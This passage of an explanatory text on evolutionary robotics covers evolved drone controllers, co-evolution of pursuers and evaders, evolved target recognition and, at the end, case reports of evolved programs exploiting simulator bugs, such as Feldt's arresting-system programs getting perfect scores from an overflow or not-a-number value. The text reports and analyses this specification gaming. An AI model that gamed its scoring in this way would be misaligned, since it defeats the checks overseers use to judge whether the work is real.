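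The system works with 20 candidates at a time and takes three to four hours to tune an aircraft from scratch. It has done this for two different quadrotors and a hexacopter, and has also tuned an aircraft with a heavy load hanging off-centre. However, it evolves 18 PID gains rather than a neural network. The PID structure already contains most of what engineers know about stabilising a drone, which leaves relatively little to search for. Even so, Howard's earlier experiments took about 70 generations with fixed mutation settings, and 24 to 28 once the settings could adjust themselves and restart.

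An aircraft that climbs until its tether is taut can stay steady by pulling against it. The fitness function rewards low speed and small tilt angles, so a controller that could not balance the aircraft by itself might still score points this way. To prevent this, Howard and Elfes used a 22-centimetre tether and had the software end any flight that went above 18 centimetres.

Keeping the aircraft so low caused another problem. Close to the floor, a rotor produces extra thrust for the same power, known as ground effect. Howard and Elfes give the usual formula,

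T / T∞ = 1 / (1 − (R / 4z)²)

where T is the thrust near the ground, T∞ the thrust far from it, R the rotor's radius and z its height. A rotor half a radius above the floor gets 33% more thrust. At one radius the gain is 6.7%, and at two radii 1.6%. Some controllers that had evolved on the short tether flew worse when the team took it off, partly because of this and partly because they had never had room to move far.

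The testbed therefore has its own reality gap, because the motors and air are real but the flying space is unrealistic. Howard and Elfes reduced this gap by splitting the search into two stages. The first uses the short tether and stops once one candidate has completed the flight plan three times. The second fills the population with randomly altered copies of that candidate and continues on a 62-centimetre tether, with waypoints farther apart.

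The researchers ran the old short-tether procedure and the new two-stage search ten times each, then flew the best controller from each run 20 times on a route it had not flown before. Five of the ten short-tether controllers struggled, many of them because they began to oscillate. All ten from the two-stage search handled the route, and their average score was 91,840, compared with 69,811 for the short-tether controllers. The two-stage search also took fewer generations, averaging 32.5 instead of 45.6, probably because its second stage starts from a controller that can already fly.

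The controller had so few gains that the team could check for better values than the evolved ones. They varied the three gains for height two at a time over a ten-by-ten grid and flew each combination 20 times, for a total of 6,000 flights. The best combinations scored within 3% of the evolved controller.

Such a check is impossible for a neural network with thousands of weights, and the search itself is practically impossible too. The two-stage search needs about 650 candidates, most of which fail within seconds or fly for a minute, whereas a single run of the Delft landing search needs about 320,000 landings. To evolve a network on a real drone, researchers would probably have to start with one that already flies in simulation and use the aircraft only for the final adjustments.

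Recent flight tests of evolved controllers are hard to find. Those described here date from 2020 or earlier, and the learned controllers that flew in 2025, on the quadrotor of Hegre and colleagues and on the Delft racing drones, were trained by reinforcement learning. Simulators have become much faster since the landing networks flew, and training for the racing drones varied the simulated physics far more widely than the 5% used in the triangle experiment. An evolved network trained under those conditions might transfer from simulation to a real aircraft where the rotor-speed network failed to, but testing this would require new flights.

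## Experiments in which pursuers and evaders evolve against each other

In co-evolution, two populations evolve side by side and each supplies the other's opponents. Catching an evader can therefore become harder or easier during the search, while hovering stays equally hard throughout. A pursuer's fitness depends on which evaders it meets, so its score can rise because it improved or because the evaders got worse.

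Researchers accept this drawback because co-evolution supplies opponents whose skill increases gradually. If a search for a pursuer starts with one expert evader, every random network fails to catch it and scores zero, which leaves selection no basis for choosing among them. When the evaders also start out random, some pursuers catch some of them straight away, and the evaders become harder to catch only as they evolve.

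The theory of pursuit predates these experiments and is partly military in origin. Rufus Isaacs's 1965 textbook is subtitled *A Mathematical Theory with Applications to Warfare and Pursuit*. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AgilePE* that Isaacs's equations give optimal strategies for vehicles with simple motion but become impractical to solve for the full dynamics of an aircraft.

### Three strategies that beat one another in a circle

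In this example, two drones play tag, each trying to touch the other first. A drone using Rush flies straight at its opponent. A drone using Dodge waits for an attack, moves aside and tags the attacker as it passes. A drone using Feint fakes an attack so that a dodging opponent moves too early, but a rushing opponent catches it during the fake. The table gives invented win rates for these three strategies and a fourth, all-rounder controller.

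| | Against Rush | Against Dodge | Against Feint | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Dodge | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Feint | 20% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| All-rounder | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If the whole population plays Rush, a mutant that plays Dodge wins 80% of its games. Its descendants spread until nearly every drone plays Dodge, and by then they win only half their games. Feint then displaces Dodge in the same way, and Rush displaces Feint. After these three takeovers, the population is playing Rush again. The average in the last column stays the same throughout, although each takeover looks like progress because the newcomer starts out winning 80% of its games.

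The all-rounder is the best controller in the table, but selection favours Dodge in a population of Rush players, because Dodge wins 80% of its games against them and the all-rounder wins 60%.

### Wheeled predators and prey

In the 1990s Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller co-evolved simulated pursuers and evaders whose eye positions could also evolve. The pursuers usually ended up with eyes at the front, like cheetahs, and the evaders with eyes pointing sideways or backwards, like gazelles. According to Nolfi and Floreano's *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), both sides became good at the game, but mainly against the strategies their opponents were using at the time.

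Nolfi and Floreano's experiment used two Kheperas, miniature wheeled robots, in a white-walled arena 47 centimetres square. The predator had a camera with a 36-degree view. The prey could drive twice as fast but had only infrared sensors, with a range of 3 to 4 centimetres. Each robot's network connected its sensors directly to its two wheels, and evolution set 32 numbers in the predator's network and 22 in the prey's. A chase lasted at most 50 seconds. The predator scored 1 if it touched the prey and 0 if it did not, and the prey scored the reverse.

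Each population had 100 members and evolved for 100 generations in simulation. Every robot faced the best opponents of the ten previous generations, and the 20 highest scorers had five offspring each. A score this simple can produce quite complex behaviour. *God Save the Red Queen! Competition in Co-Evolutionary Robotics*, which describes a similar pair of robots, reports that obstacle avoidance, straight driving and visual tracking emerged without any effort to design the fitness function.

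Biologists use the term "Red Queen", after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place, for the situation in which both sides adapt and neither gains an advantage. Scores recorded during evolution can't distinguish this from stagnation, so Nolfi and Floreano added a separate test, the Master Tournament. After a run, the best robot of each generation plays the best opponent of every generation. If both sides had improved, later predators would catch nearly all earlier prey, and later prey would escape nearly all earlier predators.

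That did not happen. Averaged over ten runs, tournament performance did not rise at all. The robots were going round a cycle with two strategies on each side:

- A predator that chases usually catches prey that sits still by a wall.
- Prey that keeps moving fast outruns a chasing predator.
- A predator that waits can catch fast-moving prey when it comes close.
- Prey that sits still is safe from a predator that waits.

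In the best run, the prey evolved fast movement in generation 21, lost it 15 generations later, and evolved it again in generations 58 and 98. Some prey circled until their sensors detected the predator and then fled, a combination that could in principle have beaten both kinds of predator. But the infrared sensors left gaps at the left and right rear, and a predator approaching from there often got too close before the prey reacted.

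Nolfi and Floreano also repeated this basic experiment on real robots and saw no significant difference from the simulations in performance or in the pattern of co-evolution. Some strategies that evolved in simulation never appeared on the robots, because the greater noise of the real arena eliminated the fragile ones.

### Testing against past opponents

The usual remedy for cycling is to keep old opponents and go on testing against them. In the game of tag, against an archive with one copy each of Rush, Dodge and Feint, Dodge scores 50% and the all-rounder 60%, so selection now keeps the all-rounder. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew named such an archive of opponents the Hall of Fame. The Delft landing search also had a hall of fame, but only to avoid losing good networks.

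Nolfi and Floreano drew each robot's ten opponents at random from an archive of all earlier generations. With this archive, tournament performance rose steadily, and the robots refined their strategies instead of replacing them. In direct matches, robots evolved with the archive were somewhat better than those evolved without it, though by less than expected from the tournament results.

They then gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view, and the advantage disappeared. Both populations now improved over the generations without an archive, probably because the prey could respond to a better predator by refining its escape instead of switching to another strategy. Adding the archive raised the tournament results further, but robots evolved without it tended to win direct matches against those evolved with it. Results varied a lot between runs.

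The Master Tournament therefore measures less than general skill, because it tests a robot only against opponents from its own run, and selection with an archive favors robots that beat those same opponents. A robot can do very well on this test and still lose to an opponent from another run. The archive also makes robots less likely to face current opponents. By the hundredth generation, a robot that draws ten opponents from all the earlier generations has only about a one-in-ten chance of meeting the most recent champion.

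### When one side wins everything

Co-evolution can also stall when one side becomes too strong, a problem called disengagement. If no pursuer catches any evader, every pursuer scores zero and every evader gets the maximum score. Selection then picks parents at random on both sides while mutation continues to change the weights. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, point out that populations close to the optimum are likely to degenerate during disengagement, since most random changes to a good controller make it worse.

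Cartlidge and Bullock add that few of the existing remedies for co-evolution's problems address disengagement. A hall of fame can help the losing side, whose members may perform differently against older, weaker opponents, but it can't distinguish between the winners, who beat those opponents too. Their solution is to hold back the stronger side by changing its scoring so that winning every contest no longer earns the highest score. This reduced the effects of disengagement in a toy problem about counting the ones in strings of bits, which is very different from a chase between robots.

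A finer score may help too. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) describes a later predator-and-prey experiment with simulated robots, in which the score depends on how long the predator takes to make contact. Even if every prey is caught, those that last 40 seconds score better than those that last ten. Such a score doesn't help when no predator catches anything.

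### Two aircraft that avoid each other

None of these difficulties arises when both vehicles are trained for the same outcome. Behjat, Gabani and Chowdhury (2019), in *Training Detection-Range-Frugal Cooperative Collision Avoidance Models for Quadcopters via Neuroevolution*, evolved a network for two identical quadrotors on a collision course. Both aircraft carry the same network, so they can coordinate their manoeuvres without exchanging messages.

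The network takes the positions and velocities of both aircraft and selects one of two manoeuvres. Either one aircraft slows down while the other speeds up, or both turn left. The network also sets the size of the change, up to 5 metres a second or 30 degrees. Afterwards both aircraft return to their original paths and schedules. An ordinary controller flies the resulting trajectory, so the network makes one decision per encounter and does not control the motors directly.

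Most work on collision avoidance minimises distance, energy or risk. Behjat and colleagues minimised the detection range, meaning how far away the aircraft must notice each other for the manoeuvre to work. A short range allows cheaper sensors and leaves more margin in bad weather. For each angle of approach θ, an inner search finds the range r*(θ) at which the manoeuvre only just keeps the aircraft 1.42 metres apart, or twice their diameter. The score of a network f is its worst case,

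R(f) = max r*(θ)

taken over 36 training angles from 5 to 180 degrees in steps of five, where 180 degrees is head-on. Lower is better. Because the 36 encounters never change, a drop in this score is a real improvement on them, which a pursuer's score cannot guarantee.

The search used a NEAT-like method called AGENT. A population of 100 found its first workable network in generation 3 and finished 30 generations in about three and a half hours on a workstation. The final network has four hidden units. The search was this fast because it computed the distance between the two planned curves instead of simulating the flight dynamics. A separately trained classifier, which was wrong about 13 to 14% of the time, threw out manoeuvres that the flight controller probably couldn't follow.

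Behjat and colleagues tested the network at every whole-degree angle from 1 to 180, and the aircraft stayed more than 1.42 metres apart in every test. The test is weaker than it sounds because 36 of the 180 angles were used in training and nearly all of the others lie within two degrees of a training angle. The starting speed was also always 16.67 metres a second, and both aircraft flew at the same height. Behjat and colleagues also show two encounters in a full simulation of the dynamics, one at 10 degrees and one head-on, and the manoeuvres worked in both. They did not fly real aircraft.

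For six angles, they compared the network with particle swarm optimisation, a search method in which candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far. The search looked for the best manoeuvre for one encounter at a time. The network needed less than 2 metres more detection range than the manoeuvres found this way, except at angles above 140 degrees, where the gap was larger.

Encounters close to head-on are the hardest because the aircraft approach each other so fast. At equal speeds V, they close at 2V sin(θ/2), which is about 3 metres a second at 10 degrees and 33 metres a second head-on. The score depends on the worst case, which probably also lies near head-on because the required range grows with the angle. Improvement at those angles would therefore have raised the score most, but the search still fell short there.

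The case for using evolution on this problem is not very strong. The swarm needs up to 1,200 evaluations per encounter, so it could have produced 90 optimised examples for supervised training with the same number of evaluations as the evolutionary search. Behjat and colleagues consider 90 very few to train the three models required. But 90 examples spread evenly over 180 degrees would give one every two degrees, more than twice as dense as the 36 angles used in evolution.

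This training also assumes that the other aircraft will cooperate. A network evolved alongside its own copy has not been trained with an aircraft that holds its course or turns right, and Behjat and colleagues leave encounters between different types of aircraft to future work.

### Quadrotors trained against frozen opponents

Recent pursuit experiments with drones train the networks by reinforcement learning but still use the archive. In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a pursuer and an evader for two identical quadrotors weighing about 40 grams each. The pursuer wins in simulation by coming within 10 centimetres of the evader, and there is no capture device.

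Training runs for 13 generations. In each one, the gradient method PPO trains a new pursuer against a frozen collection of earlier evaders, and a new evader against a frozen collection of earlier pursuers. The two new networks then join the collections, which also contain some simple hand-written opponents. Because the opponents' weights stay fixed within a generation, a rising score means the new network is improving against that collection.

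One version of the method draws opponents equally. The other favours difficult ones, with a rule adapted from AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. It chooses opponent j with probability

p_j = 0.7/N + 0.3 · c_j² / Σ c²

where N is the number of opponents and c_j is the share of games that the current network loses to opponent j. If there are three opponents and the network loses 10%, 50% and 80% of its games to them, it will meet them in about 24%, 32% and 45% of its training games. The first term makes sure that no opponent ever disappears from training, however easy it has become.

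Sánchez Roncero and colleagues compared both versions with training against only the latest opponent. They tested each method's final networks against those of the other two, which avoids the weakness of the Master Tournament. The score is the lower of the win rates as pursuer and as evader, so a method can't score well by producing a strong pursuer and a weak evader.

| Opponents during training | Standard starting positions | 60 varied starting positions |
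|---|---|---|
| Archive, difficult ones favoured | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Archive, all equally likely | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Latest opponent only | 0.27 | 0.15 |

These are averages over three training runs per method. Pursuers trained with an archive that favoured difficult opponents also kept their ability to catch evaders from earlier generations, while those trained only against the latest opponent kept less of it.

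The sampling rule also made the pursuers worse at catching a hovering drone. The hovering opponent shared a single archive entry with opponents that flew circles and figures of eight, so as the pursuer got better at catching the moving ones, the rule sampled the whole entry less often. Giving the hovering drone its own entry fixed this. An archive therefore prevents forgetting only if training keeps using the opponents in it.

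The team then flew the networks on real quadrotors without further training, using a motion-capture system to track both drones. The pursuer trained with the favoured-difficulty archive caught its opponent in 27 of 31 flights. The evader trained the same way survived 8 of 11, but it lost two of its three flights against the pursuer trained only on the latest opponent. Capture was somewhat easier than in simulation because the team widened the capture radius to 15 centimetres to allow for the propeller guards.

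This design keeps several ideas from the 1990s. The frozen collection is a Hall of Fame, and the researchers check for progress by testing every generation against every other in a grid, as Nolfi and Floreano did. A gradient method that improves one network at a time replaces random mutation and the selection of parents. The "population" is a record of past networks, which never reproduce.

### Whether the archive is always worth having

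Tang and colleagues' results are less favourable to archives. Their pursuer has to keep the evader within a 60-degree cone of view and a range of 3 metres, while the evader tries to escape that region. They compared plain self-play, in which the newest pursuer and the newest evader train against each other continuously, with training against opponents drawn from an archive, either sampling all opponents equally or favouring difficult ones. Every network received the same amount of training.

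Plain self-play produced misleading scores, as one would expect from the game of tag. In two runs, the share of time for which the pursuer kept its current opponent in view rose from 16% at the start to 91% and 79% at the end. Against one fixed evader, saved after 10,000 updates, the pursuer's score peaked at 73% and 71% after the same number of updates, then fell to 54% and 43%. The evader also got worse at escaping a simple scripted pursuer, which kept it in view 4% of the time after 5,000 updates and 12% at the end. At least part of the rise in the pursuer's score therefore came from facing a weaker opponent.

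Self-play produced the best pursuer and the best evader when results were averaged over learned opponents from all three methods. The archive that favours difficult opponents produced the better pursuer against evaders trained with either kind of archive. Both archives produced evaders that were harder for the scripted pursuer to follow. Each method had only two training runs, so the ranking could easily change with more.

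The two studies may disagree partly because they used different baselines. In Tang and colleagues' self-play, both networks change a little at a time, so each faces a slowly changing opponent. In the latest-opponent training that Sánchez Roncero and colleagues tested, a network trains against one frozen opponent for a whole generation, or 50 million simulation steps. This gives it far more opportunity to specialise in that opponent and forget how to play against others, so an archive of past opponents can help more. The games also differ, since one rewards intercepting an opponent and the other rewards keeping it in view.

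Tang and colleagues chose a self-play pair for their ten real flights, all of which ended without a crash. The pursuer kept the evader in view 64% of the time on average, the same as in simulation, although individual flights varied about three times as much as simulated ones. Because all ten flights used the same pair, the training methods were compared only in simulation.

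## Experiments on evolving target recognition

In flight tests by Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, a motion-capture system gave the pursuing drones the position of their target. Outside a laboratory, a drone has to find its target with its own sensors.

Unlike a classifier labelling still images, a robot searching for an object affects what it sees next by turning its body or camera. This makes training harder, because there is no fixed set of images with correct answers. It can also make recognition easier, because the robot can move until a very simple test is enough. Floreano and Suzuki remark that engineers often have computers process an entire image at once, whereas animals explore it over time.

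### A triangle, a rectangle and two patches of light

In *Seeing the Light*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) evolved a camera-guided robot on real hardware, which to their knowledge had not been done before. The robot is a cylinder 15 centimetres wide that hangs from a frame and moves as if it had two wheels. Its camera produces images of 64 by 64 pixels, but the controller receives only three numbers. Each is the average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 15, of 25 pixels scattered over a round patch of the image. The genome sets the position and size of the three patches and the wiring of the controller, a small recurrent network.

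The team began with a white strip 150 centimetres wide on a dark wall, then used one 22 centimetres wide. The last task used a white triangle and a white rectangle of the same height and base. The score rose as the robot got closer to the triangle, with closeness counting triple within a set distance, and fell if the robot went near the rectangle. A population of 30, starting from robots that could already find the narrow strip, needed about 15 generations, or just under a day at an hour and a half per generation. The best robot then reached the triangle from all four starting positions.

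The evolved controller uses only two of its three patches. In essence, the robot drives forward when patch 2 is bright and patch 1 is dark, and otherwise turns. When it approaches the rectangle, both patches become bright and it turns away. When it approaches the triangle, patch 1 sometimes brightens too, but a slight turn moves that patch off the triangle while patch 2 stays on it, so the robot drives forward again.

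The controller recognises a triangle by comparing the brightness at two places in the image as the robot rotates, without any description of the shape. This method is simple enough that a search of about 450 candidates found it and a 1994 personal computer could run the network. Its simplicity also makes it fragile, because the controller will treat as a triangle any object that produces the same pattern of light and dark, and it has only the two brightness values to check its answer against.

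Harvey and colleagues saw this fragility in their earlier tasks. Controllers that worked well in daylight failed under artificial light at night, and vice versa. Each evaluation lasted only about three minutes, so no candidate had been tested through a change in daylight. Some controllers also relied on features of the room other than the target. When the team started them from new positions or moved the target, they tended to chase spots of light reflected on the walls.

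The team shielded the equipment from daylight, which stopped the failure without fixing its cause. They planned to vary the lighting within each trial. Jakobi later evolved controllers for the same robot in a simulation that randomly varied everything the task did not depend on. The controllers could tell a triangle from a square under very noisy conditions and still worked on the real robot.

### Evolving where to look

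In the Sussex robot, the patches stay fixed in the camera's view once they have evolved. Floreano's group in Lausanne let the network move the window through which it views an image. In their simplest experiment, each image is 320 by 240 pixels and contains one black triangle or square, between 20 and 100 pixels high, at a random position. The window is a small three-by-three grid of cells. Two of the network's outputs classify the shape. The other four set the direction and distance of the window's next move, its magnification, and whether each cell reports an average or a single pixel.

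The network has no hidden layer, but its outputs feed back into one another. Evolution had to set only 96 weights and six thresholds. Each candidate network processed 20 pictures for 50 steps each. Its score was the share of steps on which it gave the right answer, so a network that always answered "square" would score 0.5.

After 150 generations of 100 candidates each, the best networks classified every shape correctly by the last step. They start with a fixed output, move the window to the shape and slide it along one side. They then output "square" if the side is vertical and "triangle" if it slopes. A network this simple can only detect a feature at a fixed place in its window, but moving the window lets it detect that feature in shapes of any size, anywhere in the picture.

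For comparison, Floreano's group used backpropagation to train networks that received the whole picture at once, divided into 192 cells. These never did better than guessing. The experiment shows that a moving eye can make the task much easier for a tiny network, but it is weak evidence against still-image recognition, because the networks had at most 15 hidden units and each cell averaged an area as tall as the smallest shapes. The group acknowledged that other designs might succeed, and a modern image network would do the task easily.

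The same design drove a simulated car as well as trained human drivers did on the same roads. One of its strategies was to keep the window on the edge of the road and steer by the direction of gaze. On a real wheeled robot with a swivelling camera, evolution produced two kinds of controller that avoided walls. One kind moved the camera continually, and the other kept it pointed at the edge between floor and wall. Both scored equally well, but the second kind took over the population after 12 generations. Active gaze therefore evolves when it helps, but this robot could avoid walls without it because the movement of its body was enough.

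Scanning is more useful when two patterns look identical from some angles. Suzuki and Floreano (2006) evolved robots to distinguish such patterns. The best ones scanned a small part of the visual field and identified each pattern by the order in which its features appeared.

### Flying to a signal source

An aircraft can also search for a target by its radio signal. *Design of Autonomous Navigation Controllers for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Barlow, 2004) describes evolved programs that steer a simulated fixed-wing aircraft to a transmitter and circle it. The US Navy funded the project, which was intended for jamming radar, but the search problem is the same for a distress beacon. The controllers were evolved by genetic programming and are trees of conditions and commands instead of neural networks.

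Once a second, the program receives the signal's strength, its recent trend and its direction, which is accurate only to within 10 degrees either way. It then sets the bank angle, and a conventional autopilot does the flying. Four fitness functions score each program:

- The distance to the source, divided by the starting distance, squared and averaged over the flight. Lower is better, and the division stops distant starts from dominating the average.
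- The squared distance to the source, averaged over the time spent within 10 nautical miles of it. Lower is better, which favours tight circles.
- The time spent flying with level wings while farther away than that. Higher is better.
- The average change in bank angle per second, counting only changes of more than 10 degrees. Lower is better.

Programs evolved on the first score alone turned sharply left and right nearly every second in response to noise in the direction reading. This worked in simulation but would be dangerous in a real aircraft. The last two scores discourage such turns, but a program that flies straight and level in the wrong direction does very well on both. Barlow therefore selected on distance alone for the first 200 generations, then on all four scores for another 400, using a Pareto method much like NSGA-II.

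One run took nine million simulated flights of four hours each. Of 50 runs with a fixed source that transmitted continuously, 45 produced at least one program that met a minimum standard on all four scores. When the source moved and often stopped transmitting, only 16 runs succeeded. Evolving the programs on progressively harder sources raised that number to 37.

No aircraft was available, so Barlow tested two programs on a wheeled robot whose microphones detected a 300 Hz tone from a loudspeaker. The microphones were accurate only to about 45 degrees, and programs evolved for 10-degree errors did poorly with errors that large. Two programs evolved in a new search that used the larger error reached the speaker and circled it in five trials each. The arena was so small that the trials tested only the end of the approach.

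The simulation contained only one transmitter, so these programs never had to recognise their target. They steer towards a signal without checking that it comes from the right source. More recent work on finding sources uses other kinds of learning. The system in *Chasing Ghosts* (2026) learns in simulation to follow a smell, then guides a single real drone to the source of the smell in a large indoor space.

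### Why gradients train the image network

The evolved eyes above have a few hundred adjustable numbers at most, while a network that recognises objects in ordinary photographs has millions. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured how this larger size affects an evolution strategy. They trained a network of 3,274,634 weights to read handwritten digits. At each update, they compared the direction that evolution estimated from 10,000 trials with the true gradient, which backpropagation can calculate exactly.

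The correlation averaged 3.9%, where 100% would mean the same direction and 0% no relation. This is about the expected value, which is roughly √(N/P) for N independent noise samples and P weights when N is much smaller than P. The formula gives 3.9% if the 10,000 trials are 5,000 mirrored pairs. Doubling the correlation takes four times as many trials.

Two true gradients calculated from different batches of 50 images had a correlation of 39%. Evolution would need about a million trials per update to follow the gradient that closely.

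A correlation of 3.9% was still enough to learn from. After 2,000 updates, the network trained by evolution classified 96.99% of the test digits correctly, and the one trained with gradients classified 98.69%. But evolution had processed a billion images (2,000 × 10,000 × 50), while gradient training had processed 100,000. Zhang and colleagues reached 99% with evolution after further improvements, but did not suggest that it should replace gradients for labelled data.

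The number of weights is only part of the explanation, as recent work on language models shows. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted every weight of models with up to eight billion parameters, using only 30 candidates per update. On an arithmetic puzzle, a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best reinforcement-learning result. Kaya and Hashemi have since used evolution strategies on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

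All these models had already been trained with gradients. They probably contained most of what the puzzle required, so many different small changes would improve them. A network with random weights lacks this advantage. Sarkar and colleagues did, however, train a language model from scratch by evolution, and it predicted text slightly better than a gradient-trained model of another design (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better). This was the compute-intensive run with a million candidates. Evolution can therefore train large networks from scratch, but it takes a great deal of computation to do so when correct labels are available.

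### How drones divide the work

Drone designers usually separate recognition from control. The Delft team's Abu Dhabi racing drone used separate networks for vision and control, and the evolved tree that steered the DelFly through a window relied on a separate window detector.

In Díez and Aznar's corridor robots, the controller receives 32 numbers in place of the 12,288 in the camera image. These 32 numbers tend to preserve the layout of walls and obstacles but not fine texture. To produce them, Díez and Aznar chose a type of network that gives similar images similar codes, so that a small mutation in the controller should cause only a small change in behaviour.

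A controller that relies on a separate recogniser is exposed to every mistake the recogniser makes. If a racing simulator supplies perfect gate positions during training, the controller never learns to handle gates that the recogniser misses or falsely detects.

Evolution can also design the recogniser while gradient descent trains it. In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (2017), each candidate is a network design. Gradient descent trains it on 45,000 small photographs in ten categories, and its accuracy on 5,000 others is its fitness. The search starts from deliberately poor designs so that good ones have to come from evolution.

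The choice of score also shapes these designs. In *Evolving Deep Neural Networks* (2017), fully training every candidate would have taken too much computation, so each was trained for only eight passes through the images. The winning design learned quickly, reaching 20% error after 12 passes, while a comparison network needed more than 30. Selection had favoured designs that do well after eight passes, which are not necessarily the ones that do best after 300.

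Evolution can also search for a recogniser's mistakes. The search keeps a population of images and scores each by the classifier's output, so it needs no access to the weights. Lehman describes how Nguyen and colleagues evolved a wide variety of patterns that a deep network confidently misidentified. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) compares a score that rewards confusion across all categories with one that rewards ambiguity between the two most probable categories. On handwritten digits, the first score levelled off after about 50 generations, while the second was still rising over 150. Such images prove that a classifier can fail, but a drone's camera may never capture anything like them in flight.

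### When the background gives the answer away

Ordinary scenes can cause failures too. A mountain rescue team might train a recogniser to find a missing person from the air, using drone photographs of volunteers lying on the mown field beside the base. The pictures without people come from the surrounding moor.

Reduce each picture to two measurements. Let p be +1 if a person-shaped patch is present and −1 if not. Let g be +5 for mown grass and −5 for heather, a larger number because the ground fills the picture and a person covers only a few pixels. The recogniser computes

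score = a · p + b · g

and reports a person if the score is positive. In the training pictures, p and g always have the same sign. Gradient training that starts with both weights at zero therefore increases them in the ratio of 1 to 5. Say it ends with a = 1 and b = 5:

| Picture | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person on mown grass | 1 + 25 = 26 | person (correct) |
| Empty moor | −1 − 25 = −26 | nobody (correct) |
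| Person on the moor | 1 − 25 = −24 | nobody (wrong) |
| Empty mown field | −1 + 25 = 24 | person (wrong) |

The recogniser correctly classifies every training picture and every test picture from the same two places, but it misses the person on the moor, where the search takes place. A much-repeated story about a tank detector that had learned the weather describes the same fault. Evolution does not prevent this fault, because a recogniser that uses only the grass gets a perfect score, so selection does not favour one that looks for people.

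The team can fix this by also photographing volunteers on the moor and the field without volunteers. With equal numbers of pictures of each place with and without volunteers, g no longer predicts the answer, and training leaves b at zero. But the team has to think of each misleading cue, such as the grass, the volunteers' bright jackets, the time of day and the height of the drone. Lehman lists the general problem of coping with situations that did not occur in training among five safety problems for evolved systems.

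### False alarms when the target is rare

Suppose the team has fixed this, and the recogniser detects 95% of people and raises a false alarm on 1% of empty pictures. On a test set with equal numbers of pictures with and without people, it classifies 97% correctly. The search area is 10 square kilometres, which the drone photographs in 25,000 squares of 20 by 20 metres. One of these squares contains the missing person.

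The 24,999 empty squares produce about 250 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of squares with a person in them, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Here that is 0.95 / (0.95 + 249.99), or about 0.4%. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 26,000.

Accuracy is also a poor fitness function when targets are rare. In this search, the recogniser is correct about 99.0% of the time, but one that never reports anybody is correct 99.996% of the time, so selecting for accuracy would favour the useless one. For the recogniser to score higher, the fitness function must penalise a missed person at least 263 times as heavily as a false alarm.

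The drone could fly back and take a second picture of each suspicious square. If the errors in the two pictures were independent, only 2.5 false alarms would remain, and about 27% of the alarms raised by both pictures would be real. The errors won't be fully independent, because a boulder that resembles a person will probably resemble one again from the same height and direction. A picture from a different angle is more informative, but at one minute per alarm, the second pictures would take more than four hours.

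## Case reports of evolution exploiting simulators and scoring rules

The recogniser got full marks on its training pictures because detecting grass instead of people was enough to classify them correctly. Searches for controllers have produced many similar results, and one of the best known involves software for stopping aircraft.

### Stopping an aircraft with an impossible number

Robert Feldt of Chalmers University of Technology used genetic programming to evolve software for an aircraft arresting system (*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, 1998). A landing aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer brakes the drums. For every 10 metres of cable that unrolls, the program receives the length already out and the speed of the drums, and returns the brake pressure for the next 10 metres.

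Aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes arrive at 30 to 100 metres a second and must stop within 335 metres. The cable force may not exceed 360 kilonewtons, the pilot may not feel more than 2.8 g, and each aircraft has its own limit for the force on its hook. A program is given penalty points for breaking these limits, so one that breaks none of them scores zero.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened in 1997. The paper collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, and Feldt is one of its many co-authors.

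1. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.
2. He could find no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator.
3. The programs were producing an enormous braking force. The number was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero.
4. The simulator took a force of zero to mean no strain on the aircraft, cable or pilot, and gave a perfect score.

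*An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (Feldt, 2002), published sixteen years earlier, describes the flaw differently. The programs returned "not-a-number", a value that computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. At one point in the simulation, this value made the simulator treat the aircraft as stopped without any energy being spent. Soon every program in the population returned it. Feldt traced one simulated landing, saw the fault easily, repaired it, checked the simulator for others and started again. The accounts also differ on the system's location, which is an aircraft carrier in Lehman and colleagues' version and a runway in Feldt's 1998 paper.

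The two versions of the flaw may describe parts of the same event. Feldt's programs calculated with floating-point numbers, which normally become "infinity" when they get too large. Infinity minus infinity is not-a-number, and any comparison with not-a-number is false, so a rule that adds a penalty if the force exceeds 360 kilonewtons would add nothing. Java, the language of the published experiment, also turns not-a-number into 0 when converting it to a whole number. This would explain both accounts, but neither confirms it.

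In the published experiment, Feldt ran 80 searches, each with 1,000 programs and 200 generations, and tested the best program from each on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed. The best of these 80 programs failed on 392 combinations, and the average number of failures was about 1,300. Feldt (2002) concluded in *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* that the task was too hard for the algorithm. The exploit had therefore scored better than anything the search could achieve by actually braking.

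### Errors in the simulated physics

Other simulators have given away free energy. Karl Sims's simulator for evolving virtual creatures at first used Euler's method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant for one time step and then recalculates them. (The Delft landing simulator updates the drone's height in the same way.) For a body part that swings back and forth as if on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by

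1 + ω²Δt²

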